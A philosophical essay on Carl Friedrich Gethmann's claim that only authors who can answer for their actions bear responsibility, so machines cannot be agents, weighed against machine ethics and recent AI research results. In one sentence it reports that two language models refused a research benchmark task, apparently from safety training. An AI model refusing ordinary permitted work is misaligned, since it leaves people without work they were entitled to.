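# Carl Friedrich Gethmann on responsibility and whether machines can be agents

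## Gethmann's account of action and responsibility

Carl Friedrich Gethmann (born 1944) is a German philosopher who works on logic, the philosophy of science and the ethics of technology. He holds that only a being that can be the author of its actions can bear responsibility, and that machines cannot be authors in this sense. He bases the claim about machines on a general theory of action that he developed before applying it to artificial intelligence (AI). According to this theory, an action is an attempt to achieve a purpose, and other people may ask whoever makes the attempt to justify it.

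Gethmann took his doctorate in Bochum in 1971 with a thesis on Martin Heidegger's method, qualified as a professor in Konstanz in 1978, and taught philosophy in Essen. According to his curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf* (2025), he directed the European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, an institute that studies the consequences of scientific and technical developments, from 1996 to 2012. He then held a professorship in the ethics of science at Siegen until the end of 2023, and he sat on the German Ethics Council from 2013 to 2021. Between 2018 and 2020 he chaired a working group on digital work in research at his former academy. The group's book, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* by Gethmann, Buxmann and colleagues (2022), presents his theory of action in a chapter on whether AI can replace human researchers, *Zur Frage der Ersetzbarkeit des Menschen durch KI in der Forschung* (Gethmann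 2022).

Gethmann's work comes out of methodical constructivism, a school that Wilhelm Kamlah and Paul Lorenzen founded in Erlangen in the 1960s. Its members try to rebuild the basic vocabulary of science and ethics step by step, starting from things people can already do in everyday life and avoiding circular explanations. Gethmann explains many concepts in this way through exchanges between people. For him, to assert something is to declare oneself ready to justify it to someone who doubts it. In such an exchange, a proponent makes the opening claim and supports it, while an opponent raises doubts and finally agrees or refuses. In *Konstruktive Ethik*, Gethmann (2023) applied the method to ethics as a whole. He explains justifying, acting and authorship, in that order, before he turns to particular norms.

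### Effects of causes or attempts to realise purposes

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in Karlsruhe, takes an approach similar to Gethmann's. In *Zum Handlungsbegriff in Technikphilosophie und Technikethik*, Grunwald (2009) defines an action as something that others can attribute to an actor, that the actor can perform or leave undone, and that can succeed or fail. Crossing an icy road is an action by this definition, and it may fail because the pedestrian slips. The slip itself is not an action, because it merely happens to the pedestrian and cannot succeed or fail.

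Grunwald adds that these marks are not visible in the behavior itself. A coughing fit usually just happens to a person, but someone may also cough to warn a business partner who is about to make a mistake in a negotiation. The two coughs may sound alike, so an observer has to interpret the situation to call one of them an action.

Theories of action give different accounts of the doings that pass this test. On a causalist theory, actions are effects of prior causes, such as a desire combined with a belief, or a process in the brain. On a finalist theory, actions are attempts to realise purposes. If a woman opens a window, a causalist looks for what set her arm moving, while a finalist looks for her purpose, perhaps a cooler room. Gethmann is a finalist. He appeals to agents' experience of their own doings, in which they take themselves to be authors who depend on conditions but are not caused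 to act. To sign a contract, for example, a person needs a working metabolism and must have learned to write, but neither condition causes the signature.

Gethmann holds that to will something is to have reached it as the conclusion of weighing reasons, and to set about doing it, an idea that goes back to Greek philosophy. He rejects the view that the agent is an inner force called "the will" that pushes the body into motion, which he compares to the starter of a car engine. If every movement needs a starter, the starter needs one too, and so on without end. Saying that a robber wanted to rob a bank also doesn't explain the robbery, because on this view people only ever do what they want.

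Gethmann developed these points in a German dispute over free will. Neuroscientists such as Gerhard Roth had argued that brain research leaves no basis for personal guilt and that criminal law should do without the concept. Gethmann's main argument against them rests on the difference between doing something and reporting it, which he describes as the performer's and the reporter's perspectives. Someone who says "I promise to visit you tomorrow" has normally made a promise, whereas someone who says "Somebody promises to visit you tomorrow" has at most reported one. Making the promise requires the speaker to commit to the visit, which reporting it does not. The promise therefore fails if the speaker does not set about keeping it when the time comes, while the report fails if it is unreliable.

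Gethmann uses "ascription" for what agents attribute to themselves in acting, and "description" for what an observer attributes to them. He argues that ascriptions cannot be fully reduced to descriptions. Since the natural sciences deal in descriptions of human beings, he concludes that, for methodological reasons, they have no competence over the performer's perspective. He accepts that people can be wrong about themselves. "I promised" is a report, which evidence can show to be false. But when someone says "I promise", they can correct or withdraw it, but nobody else can refute it.

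He also accuses the strict causalist of a performative contradiction, in which what someone does conflicts with what they assert. A neuroscientist who sets up an experiment pursues a purpose and chooses means to achieve it. If she concludes that everything people do is merely the effect of causes, she has to exempt her own experiment or give up the idea that she had reasons for designing it as she did.

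The argument from promising establishes less than it may seem to. The word "here" is also hard to replace with a description. A hiker may know the coordinates of every hut on the map and still not know where she is, yet her position is an ordinary geographical fact. In the same way, perhaps no description can replace the "I" of a promise, even though causes brought about every detail of the promising. Responsibility depends on who has committed themselves to what, and the example supports the narrower claim that someone with only a complete causal record of a conversation would not yet know this.

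Other philosophers have questioned this part of Gethmann's theory in a volume edited by Kähmen and Koj. Tim Rojek asks about the basis for appealing to an "experience of authorship", Kai Bühner reconstructs and criticises the case against inner mental causes, and Carlo Cordes and Vincent Gerhard examine ascription. Gethmann replies to all four.

### What others may impute, and who has to answer

Imputability is the condition under which others may rightly ascribe a deed to someone as theirs. For Gethmann it presupposes authorship. Where there is no author, an episode may well have a trigger, but nobody can impute it to the trigger as an action. (He thinks this is the situation with animals and with technical devices alike.)

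Suppose a door slams at dinner, and a guest's arm jerks and knocks over a glass of wine. The arm caused the spill, but the guest could not have prevented the jerk, and it makes no sense to ask whether the jerk succeeded. The guest therefore performed no action that could be imputed to them. The guest may apologise and fetch a cloth, and the host may expect this, but a reproach would be inappropriate.

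Now suppose the guest reaches for the salt while talking over his shoulder, and his sleeve knocks over the glass. This time he performs an action, and its purpose is to get the salt. The host can impute to him both the reaching and the avoidable failure to look. The spill counts as an unintended consequence. If the guest instead tips the glass on purpose, say to end an embarrassing conversation, the spill is the means he chose. The host can then impute the spill to him as an action, along with the interruption he intended.

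The careless version is harder for a finalist to explain, because the guest was not trying to spill anything. German criminal lawyers raised this difficulty against Hans Welzel, whose doctrine of crime also started from the purpose of an act and seemed to fit negligence badly. A finalist can reply that people are always negligent in the course of some purposeful action, in this case reaching. Grunwald gives a reason for holding the guest responsible for more than he intended. Agents can never be certain that they will achieve their purposes or avoid unintended consequences, so choosing means rationally includes considering side effects, which the guest did not do. The reply works less well for pure forgetting, such as leaving a stove on all night. It is hard to find a purposeful action that the person performed negligently, so a finalist has to rely on the fact that the person could have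 turned the stove off.

Responsibility involves a relation between people. The German verb *verantworten* originally meant to defend a cause, or oneself, before a court, and philosophers still commonly analyse responsibility by asking who answers, for what, to whom and by which norm. The entry *Handlung* (2011) in the Enzyklopädie zur Rechtsphilosophie treats action as central to this relation. Both ethics and law attach responsibility to actions, and people can follow norms only by acting.

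In Gethmann's theory, the responsible party is the author of the action. Merely being one of the causes is not enough, so the slammed door is not responsible for the wine. The author answers for the action and, if the reasoning about the careless guest is right, for consequences he ought to have considered. He answers to whoever takes the opponent's part in an exchange of reasons, in this case the host who asks what he was thinking. Gethmann's rules for such exchanges allow individuals or groups to take either part, and allow one person to take both, as people do when they examine their own conscience.

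The host and the guest also need a norm by which a justification can count as good, and on a constructivist view they can ask for reasons for that norm as well. In *Konstruktive Ethik*, Gethmann treats the ethics of virtue, benefit and duty as complementary rather than deriving such norms from a single principle. He arranges the three as filters that an ethical judgement passes through one after another.

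A dinner table is a simple case, since there is only one guest and one glass. Grunwald points to a difficulty for the ethics of technology, where hundreds of people may contribute to a product and individual engineers are often bound by instructions. Critics charge that with so much division of labour, ethics risks having no one to address. Grunwald cites Kurt Bayertz's answer that division of labour distributes responsibility among the people involved, according to their importance in the joint undertaking, rather than dissolving it. This answer keeps the link between responsibility and human authorship, though the shares may become so small that accepting one makes little practical difference.

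### The objection from physics

An agent whom nothing causes to act seems to be an exception to physics. The worry is usually put in terms of causal closure: if a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause, which leaves nothing for an agent to contribute. Gethmann has to take this seriously because he places himself in a tradition that treats the agent as a cause in its own right. He takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that people know causation first of all from bringing about the consequences of their own actions. In 1964 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed Kant's idea into a theory of agent causation, on which the person, rather than some event inside the person, causes the action.

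Gethmann replies by separating causal laws from the principle of causality. Physicists arrive at causal laws through observation and theory, but they bring to their work the principle that every event is to be interpreted as the effect of a cause. He follows the philosopher of physics Brigitte Falkenburg, who calls this a regulative principle, meaning a rule that guides research. He compares its status to that of the assumption that space is homogeneous. The idea of an uncaused author therefore does not contradict any scientific finding. It may conflict with the methodological foundations of physics, though Gethmann says this would still have to be examined.

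Gethmann adds that an action can bring something new into the world and still have causes in another respect. His model is Aristotle's account of chance. A man goes to the market on other business and happens to meet someone who owes him money. The meeting is by chance relative to his reasons for going, but each man's presence there can still have causes.

The distinction between laws and principles works better against the claim that everything has a cause than against the claim of closure. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a single radium atom decays, yet few people conclude that something non-physical does. A defender of closure can therefore give up universal causation and still insist that whatever moves an arm is physical. Physiology supports this view, since researchers who trace nerve signals and muscle contractions have not found a point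 where some other kind of force takes over. The comparison with space also only partly supports Gethmann, because physicists do test whether space is homogeneous, for example through the conservation of momentum, which follows from homogeneity. His remark that actions can have causes in another respect is a better defence.

### Whether an action can have causes and still be one's own

Compatibilists would say that this remark is all he needs, and that the idea of an uncaused author is superfluous. In their view, an action can have causes, even sufficient ones, and still belong to the agent if they are the right kind of causes. A slammed door caused the guest's jerk, while his own reasons caused the deliberate spill. For them, this difference is enough to blame him only for the deliberate spill, whatever physicists discover about the brain.

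Gethmann starts from the difference between an action and a bodily movement. He imagines a decathlete who fears a humiliating defeat and gets himself disqualified through a second false start in the 100 metres. The athlete's legs may move in the same way whether he leaves the blocks just before the gun, exactly with it or just after it, but these are three different actions. The first breaks the rules, the second is legal and ideal, and the third is legal but slow. So even if a neuroscientist could state necessary and sufficient conditions for the leg movement, that would not yet explain the calculated false start. The judge will also disqualify the athlete rather than his brain.

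Gethmann uses the word "by" to describe how a deed and a brain process belong together. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he notes that a man can poison someone by putting poison in a glass of water, which he filled by working a pump, which he worked by moving his arm. Gethmann proposes extending this series down to the brain, so that a person switches on the light by neurons firing. The firing is then the vehicle of the action, and the person is still its author. The right level of description depends on its purpose. Someone treating a disorder will look for causes, while someone deciding how to reach a goal has to think about means and ends. Gethmann gives priority to means and ends because the search for causes itself serves a purpose.

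Gethmann does not call this compatibilism. He objects that asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism already assumes that the principle of causality is adequate here. He would rather ask when it is adequate to describe what someone does as action and when as mere behaviour. The latter may be the case under hypnosis, the influence of drugs or in a psychosis.

Even so, Gethmann's position seems close to compatibilism. He has the judge disqualify the athlete even if a sufficient chain of causes led to the movement, as a compatibilist would. He also wants to reserve the word "behaviour" for cases of complete causation, and it is not clear how that fits with the verdict on the athlete. If the verdict stands, responsibility depends much less on whether a deed was uncaused than on whether someone can make a commitment, give reasons for the deed and respond to a reproach. The same would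 then have to hold for machines, so tracing every output of a system to its causes would not by itself show that the system is not an author.

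## Why Gethmann denies that machines act

If causes alone do not settle who is an author, Gethmann needs other grounds for excluding machines. He gives them in his own chapter of the 2022 book by Gethmann and colleagues, which reflects the state of knowledge in January 2021. Put in order, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. An instrument presupposes someone who uses it for a purpose. Whoever calls a device an "agent" moves the user's role into the device, which then stops being an instrument.
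2. Only an agent can give itself the rules of its action, so only an agent can be autonomous. A device gets its rules from designers and software developers, even if it goes on learning.
3. Functionalism is the view that mental abilities consist in what they do, so that any suitable system could have them. This view is false of human beings, and a device that performs as well as a person therefore need not have the person's abilities.
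4. Asserting and justifying are acts for which a speaker has to answer to others.
5. Devices cannot answer to others. People return or repair a faulty device, and it would be out of place to reproach it.
6. Devices are therefore not authors of actions, and nobody can impute to them what they cause.

Gethmann's argument depends mostly on the steps about answering to others. The earlier steps mainly remove reasons for thinking that machines might be agents.

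### Instruments, users and rules

Gethmann thinks that scientists use AI systems as a biologist uses a microscope to study cells, where the biologist is the one who does the studying. As long as AI systems are instruments, the researcher's role may change but is not under threat in principle. Talk of "digital agents" implies a different relation, in which the device itself would choose the means.

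Gethmann is right about the word "instrument", but we still need to establish whether it applies to a given system. Someone who believes that a system acts can accept his premise and conclude that the system is no longer an instrument. People can also act while being used. A diplomat uses an interpreter to negotiate, and the interpreter still acts and is responsible for mistranslations. Gethmann would have to say that people merely use devices, which is the point in dispute.

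The premise about rules concerns autonomy, which means giving oneself the rules of one's action rather than having them set by another (heteronomy). For Gethmann, calling a device "autonomous" is at most a metaphor. A self-driving car may select its own route and speed, but other people have set the standard for a good drive, and if the car improves with practice, it does so by that standard. In the next chapter of the book, by contrast, his co-author Jan C. Schmidt sees machine learning as the core of a new type of technology, to which one can ascribe autonomy and the ability to decide in a broad sense. The two may not disagree about any fact, since Schmidt is describing how such systems adapt, while Gethmann asks where their rules come from.

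The developers of a learning system choose the data, a training procedure and a measure of success. Training then adjusts a vast number of values that nobody sets by hand, so developers do not write most of the rules the system follows. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) note in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that the result often surprises even programmers. Gethmann answers that the learning takes place within rules that people laid down. But children also learn within rules that other people laid down. They do not choose their first language or table manners, and they did not design the brain they learn with. If rules from outside made someone permanently heteronomous, no adult would be autonomous.

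An adult can, however, examine a rule she grew up with, ask what justifies it and drop it if she finds no justification. This is also closer to Kant, for whom autonomy means binding oneself to rules one can endorse as rational, wherever they came from. The premise is more plausible in this form, but it now concerns what a being can do, so a device's origins no longer settle whether it is autonomous.

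It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a machine acts. When Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the research skills of language models in *TasteVal*, two of Anthropic's models refused one of the eight tasks, and the refusals were counted as missing data. A person who refuses a task may be following a principle she has thought through, but the models' refusals probably came from their safety training.

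Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers in Helsinki, defend the idea that origins matter. They argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, it would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. They rely on the American philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that two people with the same character and abilities can differ in responsibility. For example, one may have formed her values over many years, while someone implanted the same values in the other overnight, bypassing her judgement. Because a robot is engineered, it would resemble the person with the implanted values.

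Hakli and Mäkelä reach Gethmann's result by a different route. He denies that machines have the capacities of an agent, whereas they think that even those capacities would not be enough, so better machines cannot undermine their argument. The argument's weak point is upbringing, because parents also instil values in children who cannot yet judge them. Responsibility must therefore depend on something like whether a person later had the chance to revise those values. An engineered system could in principle have that chance, and it is not obvious why its manufacture should permanently count against it.

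Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the compromise that people and machines form hybrid agents in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. They argue that robots cannot be even partly responsible if they cannot be moral agents. The same follows from Gethmann's theory, in which a device can cause an outcome but can never be one of its authors.

### The case against functionalism

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for whether machines can think. Testers question people and machines they cannot see. If over many rounds the testers often cannot tell which answers come from a machine, Turing saw no reason to credit the machine with less ability to think than the people. Gethmann replies that this conclusion depends entirely on the criteria for ascribing thought. He argues that the functionalist view assumes that intelligence is measurable, needs no living body,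 and has nothing to do with being a particular individual.

Gethmann objects to measurability on the grounds that people shape their lives by qualitative standards. There is no adequate measure of how much a friendship matters or how deeply someone despairs over an illness. This is hard to deny, but it has little to do with action. A person can sign a contract and answer for it without anyone having measured her feelings. Functionalists also need not claim that everything mental can be measured. Their claim is about the roles mental states play, for instance that despair is the kind of state that makes people give up their plans.

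Gethmann distinguishes two German words for the body. *Körper* is the physical body, which a doctor can weigh, and *Leib* is the body as a person lives it. A human being is a *Leib* rather than the owner of one, so a torturer attacks the person and not the person's property. Here Gethmann follows the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger to argue that human skill depends on a bodily familiarity with situations that explicit rules cannot capture.

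The torture example may explain why punishing a machine seems pointless, since there is nobody for the punishment to hurt. But the example concerns only human beings, and some other kind of agent might not need a living body. Under Gethmann's own rules for exchanging reasons, groups can be parties, and a university has no body apart from those of its members. He can reply that the members have bodies, but then he no longer requires the party itself to have one.

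His remarks on individuality hold up less well today. He expects devices of the same build to react in the same way unless one is faulty, whereas even identical twins react differently. But language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so two copies of one model may answer the same question differently. Jaffe and Sherburn accounted for this by running each model six times on every task and including the spread between runs in their margins of error.

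Behaving randomly does not make something an individual, since dice do that too. Gethmann argues, more fundamentally, that people develop an identity by relating to their surroundings in a fairly stable way, and that they use and control symbols, whereas a device only reacts to them. A system that kept memories over many years might develop something similar. Being able to copy the system would not settle whether it had done so.

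Gethmann also refers to the American philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering messages in Chinese. The man knows no Chinese and only follows a rulebook for matching symbols, yet people outside take him for a speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding a language. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand. Gethmann says that Searle's distinction between running a program and understanding follows from his own criterion, because only a being that performs speech acts can give them a meaning. If so, the Chinese room illustrates the idea of authorship but is not independent evidence for it.

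Gethmann's remark about circular explanation is a fairer complaint. He says that computer scientists take their idea of thinking from neuroscience, while many neuroscientists take theirs from the computer. Neither group can then cite the other as proof that brains and computers do the same thing. This is a good reason to be cautious about machine thought, but not a reason to rule it out.

### Answering for what one says

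Gethmann says that someone knows something if they can justify it to anyone, whereas philosophers often define knowledge as a true conviction. On this account, knowledge is the result of a public exchange rather than a private mental event that people sometimes put into words. The justification has to follow rules, leave no gaps and avoid circular reasoning. In his view, devices can help people to assert, doubt and agree, but they cannot do any of these things themselves.

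He supports this with an everyday comparison. People blame or correct a passer-by who gives them wrong directions. If a navigation device makes the same mistake, they complain to the seller and have it repaired or replaced. Gethmann adds that nobody will ever reproach a robot for a broken promise or put it on trial, however "intelligent" it may be.

This is largely right as a description of what people do. But customs can change, and Gethmann has to explain why this one should not. He says an AI device can "a priori" never be an author, only an applier of what human intelligence has laid down. If "device" means something people merely use, the claim is true by definition, but whether every AI system is a device remains open. If it means anything people manufacture, the claim is not true by definition and needs a further reason.

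Gethmann's theory contains a criterion for being an agent, which is the ability to give reasons and to answer for them. The criterion does not mention machines, and one could apply it to a visitor from another planet. However, a system can give reasons without being able to answer for them, and this is the case with current systems.

Language models can defend a claim, respond to doubts and withdraw what they said. When a research version of Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic published the model's explanation of how it had reached the result. Such an explanation may not match the process that produced the proof, but Gethmann accepts that people's reports about themselves can also be false. He also cannot easily object that real understanding is missing behind the words, because he follows the British philosopher Michael Dummett in holding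 that meaning has to show itself in the public use of language.

Answering for reasons takes more than this. Someone who promises to visit tomorrow has to turn up, and someone caught in a false assertion loses credibility that matters to her. A chatbot that keeps no record of a conversation cannot keep a promise it made there. With a record it could, but it would still be unclear what the chatbot would lose by breaking the promise, or why anyone should blame the chatbot rather than the company that runs it.

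Present systems therefore probably fail Gethmann's criterion because of how developers build them and how people treat them, but both could change. The criterion justifies a strong presumption against machine authorship today, but not his claim that machines can "never" count as authors.

### Whether machines can replace researchers

Gethmann also claims that machines cannot fully replace people in research. This is separate from his denial that machines act, because a machine might do all the work of a laboratory without being the author of anything, just as an autopilot could fly a whole route without being a pilot who answers for the flight. Gethmann partly conflates the two claims because he regards scientists as the authors of knowledge. He does concede that devices can take over particular functions, such as memory, and perform them better than people.

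Gethmann's reasons concern judgement. He contrasts algorithms, which run through fixed steps, with heuristics, by which he means guided searching. Someone has to settle an algorithm's purpose, and with it what counts as success, before it can run. Gethmann also appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

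Testing a hypothesis requires judgement too. By standard logic, a white swan confirms the sentence "All ravens are black", because this is equivalent to "Whatever is not black is not a raven", and the swan is neither black nor a raven. Ornithologists are right to ignore swans when they study ravens, but they need some knowledge of the subject to do so, because the logic of confirmation does not exclude swans. Researchers also have no set procedure for deciding whether a simulation based on random sampling suits a model of cloud formation, so they rely on experience, inventiveness and a feel for the problem. Gethmann concludes that the idea of ultimately leaving hypothesis testing to computers is untenable.

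Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this judgement in October 2026. In eight tasks from AI research, a language model proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a second model wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding model and the same limits on time and computing. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

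This result undermines the inference that if a task has no fixed procedure, no machine can do it. Training produced a system that exercises good experimental judgement on these tasks without anyone having to write down the rules. The system's arithmetic follows an algorithm, but in working on the research problem it carries out the kind of search that Gethmann calls heuristic.

Some of Gethmann's points still hold. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and a quick, reliable score, so the models did not have to decide what was worth investigating. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

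In another trial, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In almost every run the models built their own test sets, so they worked out for themselves how to measure success, but people had set the goal.

Humans are less likely to have an advantage in inventiveness. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the literature, and it found no new structural component in any of them. The human experts' submissions did not contain any either.

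Mathematics provides a harder test for the appeal to Gödel. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). For decades mathematicians asked whether, similarly, every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself.

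Claude constructed an operator that does not. The website Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that three proof checkers accepted the formal version and that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Gethmann himself says that, except in special cases, people have to search for a proof even when they know that one exists. Here a machine did the searching. Gödel's theorem did not prevent this, because it limits what any person or computer can prove within a given formal system. To use the theorem against machines, Gethmann would have to show that people can recognise truths that no machine can, and the theorem does not show this. The formal proof also meets his requirements for a justification, because it follows rules and has no gaps or circular reasoning.

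Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, so mathematicians would have asked them to explain any mistake, whatever name was on the paper. In this case there is little left to answer for, because anyone can rerun the proof checkers. A clinical trial would be different, because readers cannot repeat the observations and depend on someone to vouch for the data.

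Scientists are already trying out other arrangements. In *KI-Agentensysteme in der Forschung*, Weßels describes Agents4Science, a Stanford conference of October 2025 that required AI authorship and also used AI to review the submissions. Machines thus filled the places of both proponent and opponent. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are debating whether a model can be a paper's co-author or even its sole author. Organisers and editors can decide whose name appears on a paper, but naming a machine does not make it able to answer for the paper. Gethmann and colleagues recommend that researchers continue to see themselves as authors of research. This advice has held up better than the prediction about judgement, because it concerns who should take responsibility rather than who does the work best.

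In a footnote, Gethmann says that Dreyfus's critique of AI remains valid regardless of progress in the field. If the critique is only about how to understand human abilities, what AI can do in 2026 cannot refute it. But Dreyfus also predicted that computers would fail at some tasks. He was scathing about chess programs in the 1960s and lost a game to one in 1967.

Later in the chapter, Gethmann presents Karl Popper's objection to theories whose defenders protect them from every possible refutation, and the footnote may seem to protect his critique of functionalism in this way. He could reply that Popper's demand applies to empirical theories, while the critique is conceptual. That would be consistent, but he could not then use the critique to predict that humans will continue to do any particular research task.

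## The dispute with machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that make moral decisions, which people in the field call artificial moral agents. Catrin Misselhorn's *Roboterethik* (2019) describes a modest example. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up any ladybird in its path, but one prototype takes the lives of insects into account and has an optional "kill button" for spiders. If Gethmann is right, the prototype makes no decisions itself, because its designers have decided about ladybirds and whoever presses the button decides about spiders.

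Gethmann and the advocates of machine ethics do not seem to have answered each other in print. In his 2022 chapter, Gethmann argues against functionalists and the idea of a thinking computer. Misselhorn sets out her position in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022) without mentioning him. Any debate between them therefore has to be reconstructed from separate texts.

### Agents without minds

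One of the most influential definitions of an artificial agent comes from two researchers at Oxford. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, start from the idea that people always describe a system at some level of abstraction, which is a choice of features to look at. A mechanic may look at a car's drive belt, for example, and an ethicist at its emissions. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

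- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent whose actions can do good or evil is a moral agent. To judge it, one sets a threshold for something observable, such as the size of the error in a drug dose. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

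Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave out free will, mental states and responsibility, and call the result "mind-less morality". This approach has the advantage of covering animals and organisations as well as software, and it lets people ask whether a system does harm without first settling whether it thinks. It also responds to a practical problem. Nobody can foresee everything a learning system will do, so if only humans count as moral agents, its designers and users may carry a disproportionate burden.

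Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, apply the definition to a program that rates job applications. Amazon once developed such a program, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". To someone who sees only the CVs and the ratings, the program reacts to input, sorts applications by itself and learns from data. At this level it is an agent, and because its ratings discriminate, it is a moral agent too. Floridi does not consider it responsible, since responsibility requires intention. He calls it "accountable", meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete it, by analogy with sanctions on a person.

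Gethmann cannot object to levels of description as such, because he also says the right description depends on its purpose. But he can object that all these levels belong to the reporter's perspective, and that a list of state changes includes no commitment. The recruitment program can pass the test even if it has never committed itself to anything.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, and its argument resembles Gethmann's remarks about rules set by developers. A user may see a program that seems to act by itself, while its designer sees a table that fixes its response to every input. If the program cannot modify this table, it is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

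This objection works for a program with a fixed table, but a learning program changes its own table. Gethmann also should not let authorship depend on how much of the mechanism someone can see, since he holds that even a complete account of a human recruiter's brain would describe only the vehicle of her actions.

His point about commitment is better, but Floridi and Sanders could accept it. They do not say that a program is an author in his sense or that anyone should blame it. The two sides largely use the word "agent" differently. They disagree more seriously about sanctions. When Amazon shut its program down, it did what people usually do with a faulty device, and calling this a sanction adds nothing. People who punish normally want the offender to understand that they condemn the deed, and the program could not understand this.

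### The argument from other minds

Floridi and Sanders ignore inner states as a matter of method. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, a thesis at Stellenbosch University, argues that nobody is entitled to require them. People cannot observe one another's intentions or feelings, and they treat others as moral agents based on what they say and do. Demanding proof of an inner life from a machine would therefore be a double standard. Tollon concludes that moral agency should depend on functions that people can check. He also thinks that a machine may one day be responsible for something no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

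Tollon's argument is a serious problem for anyone who excludes machines because they lack consciousness. Gethmann is in a stronger position because his main criterion is public: people can observe whether someone keeps a promise or withdraws a claim they cannot justify. But the argument also affects Gethmann's appeal to the experience of being an author. Each person experiences only their own authorship, so Gethmann needs some other reason to think that his colleagues are authors.

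Gethmann could say that he doesn't infer from evidence that a colleague can answer for what she says. When he argues with her, he already treats her as someone who can, and he would be doing so again if he told her he doubted it. This seems right about colleagues, but it does not explain why a machine could never take the colleague's place, since people can also argue with a language model.

A better reply is that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. Other people have bodies like one's own and learned to talk about pain by being hurt and comforted. A language model learned from an enormous amount of human text, so it would probably produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not it felt any. One can apply the same standard to both and still be much less sure about the machine. This answers the charge of a double standard, but it supports only doubt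 about the machine's inner life, not a firm denial.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, focuses on the moral significance of how artificial agents appear to people rather than on real inner states. Appearances certainly influence behaviour, and many people have shouted at a phone. But Tollon himself observes that on reflection they find their anger unreasonable and say that the phone malfunctioned, not that it misbehaved. Gethmann observes the same about navigation devices. It is less clear what people should say about a system that can discuss the reproach with them.

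The newer debate about language models often centers on whether moral agency requires consciousness. Some argue that a system that feels nothing cannot value anything. On this view, it may store "avoid causing pain" as an item with a high weight, but it cannot act for moral reasons because it does not know what pain is like. Others argue that the core capacities of a moral agent can exist without consciousness. On an intermediate view, present systems lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires, but future ones might have limited moral agency without being conscious.

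Gethmann's theory does not clearly support any of these positions. He asks whether someone can commit themselves and answer to others, and he does not list consciousness as a separate condition. Consciousness might still matter indirectly, if only a being with feelings has anything to lose. But a university, which has no feelings of its own, can lose its reputation and funding.

### Moral roles without agency

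Fritz and colleagues, a group of theologians and information systems researchers in Bavaria, are closer to Gethmann. Like him, they contrast explanations by purposes with explanations by causes, and they want to reserve the terms "agent" and "moral agent" for human beings. They criticise Floridi and two other philosophers of technology, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Johnson holds that computers carry the intentions of their designers and users and so are part of human action. Verbeek thinks that people and technologies shape moral decisions together. For instance, an ultrasound scan may present expectant parents with a choice about the pregnancy that they would not otherwise have had.

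According to Fritz and colleagues, all three tend to include the behaviour of computers in moral agency, which makes it hard to distinguish what people did from what a machine caused. This criticism seems least fair to Johnson, who calls computer systems moral entities but explicitly denies that they are moral agents.

In an earlier article, Fritz and Brandt (2019) tested the three models on the Volkswagen diesel scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and only then reduced the exhaust gases properly. It would be odd to say only that the software deceived the inspectors, because people had ordered it, written it and kept quiet about it. Fritz and Brandt warn that calling technology an agent risks leaving responsibility unclear in such networks of people and software.

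This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that machines are not agents. If a director orders an accountant to falsify the books, there are two agents, and the accountant's part in the fraud does not obscure the director's. The software differs from the accountant because nobody can hold it to account, which is Gethmann's premise. The argument about unclear responsibility relies on that premise and cannot replace it.

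One can also describe what artefacts contribute without calling them agents. Brey (2014) proposes a "structural ethics" that studies whole networks of people, animals, things and organisations, and he calls anything in them that has moral implications a "moral factor". Fritz and colleagues report that the French sociologist Bruno Latour described a hotel key with a heavy fob as acting more morally than the guest, because the fob's size makes the guest hand the key in at reception. In Brey's terms, the fob is a moral factor because it changes what guests do, but the hotelier who chose it is the one who acted.

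Gethmann could accept this, because he does not deny that devices affect what people do. But Brey is more cautious about the future. He thinks some advanced robots may have capacities for moral deliberation that make them resemble human moral agents. This caution seems justified, because Gethmann has not shown that machines can never be authors.

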